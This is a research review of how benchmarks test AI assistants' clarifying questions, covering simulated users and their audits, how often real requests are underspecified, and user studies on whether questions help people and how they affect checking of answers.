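*PersonaChatBench* also checks whether its simulated users stick to their persona and the permitted facts. A judge model passed an average of 95.7% of conversations. That average excludes health, where the judge reviewed individual traits and gave no overall verdict, so it doesn't cover the private and forthcoming patients. The main results include the conversations that failed the audit.

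InfoQuest could combine the two designs by giving the influencer and the student each a forthcoming and a reserved version, making four conversations per message. If an assistant did well only with the forthcoming versions, it was probably relying on the user to volunteer information.

### Strict or cooperative

The best reason to make a simulated user strict is that the assistant then gets information only by asking for it. Yang and colleagues add that a user limited to clarification has less opportunity to invent things and is easier to check.

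Comparisons with people also suggest that ordinary simulated users are too helpful. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 451 real participants with 31 language models playing the customer in τ-bench conversations. The simulated customers were too cooperative and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity, and agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports the same pattern in work by Naous and colleagues, in which assistants did worse with a simulated user trained on real conversations.

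The argument for a cooperative simulated user is that real people volunteer information. A chef asked "What are you making?" may well reply that it's a custard for forty and that the oven runs hot. "Is there anything else I should know?" is often a good question because the person may remember something important. A simulated user that always answers "No, that's all" would train an assistant to stop asking it.

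Strict users can also be unrealistically persistent. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that τ-bench's customer can end the conversation only when its goal is met. A real customer who has had to say "be more specific" three times might leave.

For a test of clarifying questions, a sensible compromise is a simulated user that answers everything the assistant asks about, as VagueBench's does, and volunteers nothing else. If the assistant openly invites the user to add something, the user could reveal one fact, but only the first time in a conversation. Running the same assistants with a cooperative user as well would show how much of each score depends on the user's help.

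### When the assistant guesses wrong

A simulated user also has to react realistically when an assistant makes a claim or a guess instead of asking. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) studied a related reaction in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Huang selected replies in which the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated. Language models then wrote the user's next message, and a judge model labelled whether each real or simulated message disputed the assistant's reply.

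| Who replies | Pushed back after a challenge | Pushed back after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

The Claude models wrote replies for only about 200 of the roughly 1,800 conversations, but real users' rates in that subset were similar to their rates overall. Real users pushed back more when the assistant disagreed with them. GPT-6 Luna did not, while Opus pushed back much more when the assistant disagreed, but far too often whether it disagreed or not.

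Luna's pushback depended mainly on whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a user's position that the judge considered wrong, Luna disputed it 58% of the time, even though it was playing that user. Real users did so 12% of the time. In one conversation, a user claimed that, as seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user repeated the claim, while Luna explained what was wrong with it.

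In 21% of its replies after a challenge, Luna also said that the assistant had misread the request, compared with 6% for real users. An AI auditor read 40 of these replies and found that about half reinterpreted the request, often by inventing something the user had never mentioned.

Showing Luna real users' replies as examples didn't make it more sensitive to disagreement. Telling it to use only knowledge the user had shown, and to react to whether the assistant agreed, restored the difference between its replies to challenges and its replies to endorsements, mostly because Luna stopped correcting its own position. Luna still disputed roughly half of the challenges that the judge considered wrong.

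Huang's numbers depend on a judge model, and with one of two alternative judges, Luna and real users showed almost no difference in their sensitivity to disagreement. The conversations also concern stated opinions, not misread requests. But the finding suggests a risk that any test that lets users correct a wrong guess will make guessing look safer than it is. A simulated user may spot the mistake with knowledge the real person lacks, or offer a correction that a real person wouldn't bother to write.

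### What a test should publish

The measures used to audit simulated users also need testing. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in simulated users and tested whether four existing sets of quality measures detected them. The faults included putting all the requirements into the opening messages, forgetting constraints, and approving broken work. Two sets detected six faults each, one detected five, and the set from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* detected none.

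Zhou and colleagues' own measures caught all ten, but the team designed them in response to these gaps. The measures cover three levels: whether simulated users rank agents in the same order as a trusted reference, whether they behave like real users as a group, and whether each one keeps to its own goal, constraints and character. None of the six simulated users they compared came first on all three, so a single quality score would hide differences between the levels.

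A benchmark built on ambiguous opening messages could publish the following checks. Several use a scripted assistant, which sends prepared messages in place of the model under test.

| Check | Fault it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Print the simulated user's instructions and all the hidden contexts | Rules that favour one style of asking |
| Count the facts revealed to a script that only gives advice | Volunteering |
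| Count the facts revealed to a script that only repeats "Anything else?" | Rewarding empty questions |
| Ask for every hidden fact by name and count the correct answers | Withholding |
| Ask several times about things the hidden context doesn't cover | Inventing details |
| Have two people read at least 100 conversations, and report fatal errors separately | Faults that no script anticipates |
| Plant known faults and report how many the audit catches | An audit that misses problems |
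| Rank the assistants with a strict user, a cooperative user and a sample of real people | Conclusions that depend on the choice of user |

The four scripted checks would cost little. For InfoQuest, they would add about a ninth to the number of conversations it has already run.

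## Evidence from real users

Conversation logs give some evidence of whether people send ambiguous requests like the generated ones. Testing whether people are better off when an assistant asks a clarifying question requires experiments with people. Generated messages and simulated users can't show either.

### How often real requests leave something out

Estimates of how many real requests are underspecified vary widely with the definition. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) used GPT-4o to label 500 English queries from WildChat and reported that more than 75% lacked the detail needed for a concrete answer. Herlihy and colleagues counted only queries that were hard to answer well without the missing facts, and got 23% for OpenAssistant. Zhang and colleagues reported over half for a commercial assistant. One WildChat user, quoted in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*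 (2025), asked for "a long poem about AI". The request doesn't specify a form or tone, but a model can still write a good poem.

Users' behavior after the first reply is better evidence because they know what their request meant. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to label turns in WildChat and Bing Chat. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns and reworded an earlier request in 5%. In MultiWOZ, a dataset where a person plays the assistant, the rates were 3% and 4%, but the different tasks make direct comparison difficult. Among WildChat users with several sessions, 10.7% of sessions began with the user repeating or correcting a request from the previous half hour.

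*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* reports a higher figure for WildChat conversations with more than one turn, where 31% of user messages were new attempts at an earlier request. Most of these attempts told the assistant what to change. The figure excludes people who gave up after one bad answer.

User corrections are only indirect evidence of ambiguity. A user who writes "I meant JavaScript" may not have named the language in the original request, or may have named it and been ignored by the assistant.

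Shaikh and colleagues also report that people were three times as likely as language models to ask for clarification, comparing human users (6% of turns) with model assistants (2%). The people who played the assistant in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2% of their turns. Human and model assistants differed more clearly in follow-up questions, which seek additional information. Users asked 15.6 times as many of these as the language models did, but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants. Some follow-up questions would count as clarifying questions in a test like InfoQuest, and the annotators often disagreed about which label to use.

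People leave out details even when their task is to pass everything on. In an experiment described in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), annotators had to convey a complete instruction through a chat, but did so only 34% of the time. Leaving details out can also be a sensible way to work. In the 11,579 programming sessions analyzed in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), developers rarely specified the task at the start and refined it as they went. Some of them may prefer reacting to a draft over answering a list of questions.

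### How the generated messages compare

InfoQuest's messages are about the right length. Its ten published examples have 9 to 17 words. Three critically underspecified queries that Herlihy and colleagues print have 12, 14 and 22 words, after some shortening.

The content differs more. One real user wanted somewhere to park "near 72nd St" and another wanted little-known YouTube channels about science and technology. Both say what they want but leave out their circumstances or tastes. The third wrote, "A friend of mine barely talks to me anymore and I don't know why." This is the closest to an InfoQuest message, since the sender could want comfort, an explanation or help with a difficult conversation. None of the three contains an unexplained "this", whereas six of InfoQuest's ten do. Three chosen examples can't show how common unexplained references are in real messages, but they show that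 a request can be seriously incomplete without one.

Real users do write "this", but it often refers to a file, some pasted text or an earlier turn. In the multi-turn WildChat conversations, opening messages made up 27% of what users sent, so most messages followed earlier turns. A request like "Can you explain to me how to best analyze this sequence of events?" may be clear as a third message.

An assistant may also remember a user from earlier sessions. In *MultiSessionCollab* (2026), 19 people each completed three sessions with an ordinary assistant and three with one that stored their preferences. Memory substantially improved the collaboration, although applying preferences from one kind of task to another remained difficult. An assistant that already knew about the international student's tight budget would have no reason to ask about it, but asking might still earn credit on InfoQuest's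 checklist.

A benchmark could run each opening message with no stored information, with a stored note that clarifies what the user means, and with a stored note about something else. A good assistant would ask a clarifying question in the first and third cases and answer directly in the second.

### What questions do to the way people check answers

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether being asked clarifying questions changes how closely people check an assistant's reply. The 180 participants were native English speakers recruited through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. Half answered two clarifying questions before the assistant replied, and the other half got a reply straight away.

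Each person worked through three of six everyday decisions: buying earbuds, fitting a smart lock, planning a trip to New York, renting an apartment, buying a car and arranging a group dinner. Every decision had three parts, each combining a fixed requirement with a preference that the request left open. The questions covered the preferences in two of the three parts. Participants pressed a button to send a prepared opening request instead of writing their own.

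The software also assembled each reply from three prepared paragraphs, following the participant's stated preferences where the assistant had asked about them and choosing at random where it hadn't. One of the three replies met every requirement, and the other two each broke one. For example, if a participant said they would rather fit the lock themselves, a faulty reply followed that preference but recommended a lock whose mounting bracket would take two weeks to arrive, when the lock had to be installed within one.

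Zheng and colleagues timed how long participants spent on each reply and recorded whether they would use it unchanged, which paragraphs they wanted changed and what they would ask the assistant to do. At the end, the researchers explained each planted error and asked participants whether they had noticed it.

| Measure | No questions | Two questions | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a reply | 80.7 s | 55.0 s | 0.003 |
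| Accepted a correct reply unchanged | 61% | 76% | 0.039 |
| Accepted a faulty reply unchanged | 39% | 52% | 0.034 |
| Left the faulty paragraph unchanged | 57% | 66% | 0.12 |
| Named the error in a follow-up request | 38% | 30% | 0.14 |
| Said afterwards that they had noticed the error | 50% | 40% | 0.075 |
| Wrote a follow-up request | 54% | 40% | below 0.05 |
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 0.043 |

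A table in the paper confirms that the people who weren't asked questions wrote more follow-up requests, although one passage about these requests gives both groups the same label.

The questions clearly made people more likely to accept a reply. It is less clear that they made people miss more errors, because none of the three measures tied to the error itself was statistically significant at the 0.05 level. People shown the questions accepted correct replies more often by 15 percentage points and faulty ones by 13, so both groups distinguished good replies from bad about equally well.

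Part of the extra acceptance was probably justified. Without questions, the assistant chose between options at random, and some people rejected a reply because they preferred the other option. Requests for the other option fell from 19% of replies to 11% when the assistant had asked a question.

The stronger evidence that participants checked less comes from within the group that answered questions. They named the error in 23% of faulty replies when it was in a part the assistant had asked about, and 37% when it was in the other part (p = 0.019). After telling the assistant that they would install the lock themselves, people seem to have treated installation as settled and overlooked the delivery date.

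The experiment can't separate the effect of being asked a question from the effect of getting a personalised reply. To separate them, a third group could receive equally personalised replies based on a profile filled in earlier, with no questions during the conversation. The experiment also can't show whether asking leaves people better off overall, because two-thirds of the replies in each group contained an error, whereas in ordinary use a good question should make errors rarer. Participants also didn't have to live with the lock or the apartment, so they may have checked the replies less than they would for their own decisions.

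### Experiments that favour asking

People mostly like being asked clarifying questions about their own health. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, had 130 people discuss a real health question with two assistants, in random order and without knowing which was which. One was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which asked a clarifying question in 8% of its first replies. The other was a version trained to ask, which did so in 88%. Participants preferred the trained version for its helpfulness, the relevance of its questions, and how well it tailored its replies and understood their goals. They had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency or which assistant they would choose for a future question.

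The version that asked questions also had a different layout, with its best answer so far in a separate column beside the questions. People didn't have to wait for an answer, so the result supports asking questions while giving an answer more than it supports asking them first. The study measured what people thought of the advice but not whether it was medically sound.

Smaller studies by the same team show that users' reactions to questions depend heavily on how the assistant presents them. In one, eight of ten people preferred an assistant that asked questions for at least four turns before answering. In another, the questions came in the middle or at the end of long answers, and only one person in ten directly answered any. One participant took them for "rhetorical questions". A benchmark would count the assistant's replies in both studies as asking, and a simulated user would answer the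 questions in both.

People also tend to prefer documents written using their answers to follow-up questions, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. In *Follow-Up Questions Improve Documents Generated by Large Language Models* (Tix, 2024), 65 people requested a short document, answered three questions about it, and compared a version that used their answers with one that didn't. In 71 comparisons, they preferred the version with answers 41 times and the other 25 times, and had no preference 5 times. The reported p-value of 0.028 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test on the same counts gives about 0.07. The model was also told to add "creative original insights" in the version with answers but not in the other, which may explain some of the preference. In the 36 cases where people went on to revise a document, the preference shrank to 18 against 13.

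In Tix's exit survey, 59% of respondents disagreed that answering questions was annoying, and 84% said they would answer them if this improved the results. The second figure is weak evidence of how people feel when the results don't improve.

Prompting a model to ask more questions can slow people down. In *CollabLLM* (2025), 201 people each wrote a document with one of three assistants: a standard Llama model, the same model prompted to be proactive, or a version trained to consider how its replies would affect the rest of the conversation. People finished 10.4% sooner with the trained version than with the standard one, and 15.6% sooner than with the prompted one, which implies that prompting made people about 6% slower. One participant complained that the prompted assistant "asked me the same questions over and over". However, everyone had to continue for at least eight turns, so the study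 can't show how the assistants compare when people can stop after the first draft.

Better questions can save time. In a preregistered study by M R and colleagues, 76 people tried to recreate pictures with an image generator, answering an assistant's questions for as long as they liked. The images matched better with the trained assistant than with the comparison assistant, even though people answered an average of 2.81 questions instead of 4.90. Sessions took 440 seconds instead of 534. Both assistants asked a question at every turn, so the study doesn't test whether asking is better than answering immediately.

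Satisfaction alone is a poor measure of whether a clarifying question helped. *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024) describes a study of voice search in which clarification improved people's experience even when the system performed no better. This is a reason for benchmarks to measure results separately from user satisfaction.

### How many questions people will answer

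Three studies of product search and recommendation suggest that people will answer far more questions than a chat assistant normally asks. They are *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* (2020), *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020) and *Learning to Ask* (2024).

| Study | Questions answered per product | Questions people said they would answer |
|---|---|---|
| *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* | Average 15, median 12 | 10–20 (71% of people) |
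| *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* | Average 11.4, median 7 | 6–10 (about half of people) |
| *Learning to Ask* | Average 9, median 10 | 6 on average |

These numbers are probably too high for InfoQuest's kind of conversation. The participants had a target product to find, and in two of the studies they were crowdworkers. The questions were also very easy, and quicker to answer than one about what is wrong with a friendship. In *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems*, the median answer took five seconds, so 15 answers would take little more than a minute.

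The reasons people stopped answering questions are more useful than the totals. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, 38% stopped because they had found the product, 34% because they were tired and 22% because the questions were irrelevant. In *Learning to Ask*, 12% of users' answers contradicted the product information and another 11% were "not sure". A simulated user that always knows the answer therefore makes questions look more valuable than they are.

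### Measuring the cost of a question

The worked examples from decision theory used an assumed penalty for each question, such as 0.1. A benchmark could measure this penalty instead by randomly assigning people with real requests to an assistant that asks first, one that answers immediately, or one that answers and asks in the same reply. Timing should run from the opening message until the person has a usable result, so that it includes answering questions and correcting wrong guesses. Zheng and colleagues timed people only after the reply arrived, so their 26-second reduction in review time isn't a net saving, and some of it may come from people skipping checks they should have done.

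The researchers should also record how often people ignore a question or leave the conversation, and which assistant they choose for their next task. Their choice of assistant reflects both how much the questions helped and how much of a burden they were.

The quality of the result needs a separate check by someone who knows the user's requirements. If the acceptance rates in *Is That Clear?* held elsewhere, people would accept 39% of faulty replies when the assistant didn't ask a question and 52% when it did. Asking would then have to cut the share of faulty replies by more than a quarter before people accepted fewer of them. If questions cut that share from 40% to 20%, the share of all replies that were both faulty and accepted would fall from about 16% to 10%. If questions cut it only to 35%, the share both faulty and accepted would rise to about 18%, and the assistant that asked more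 often would do more harm.
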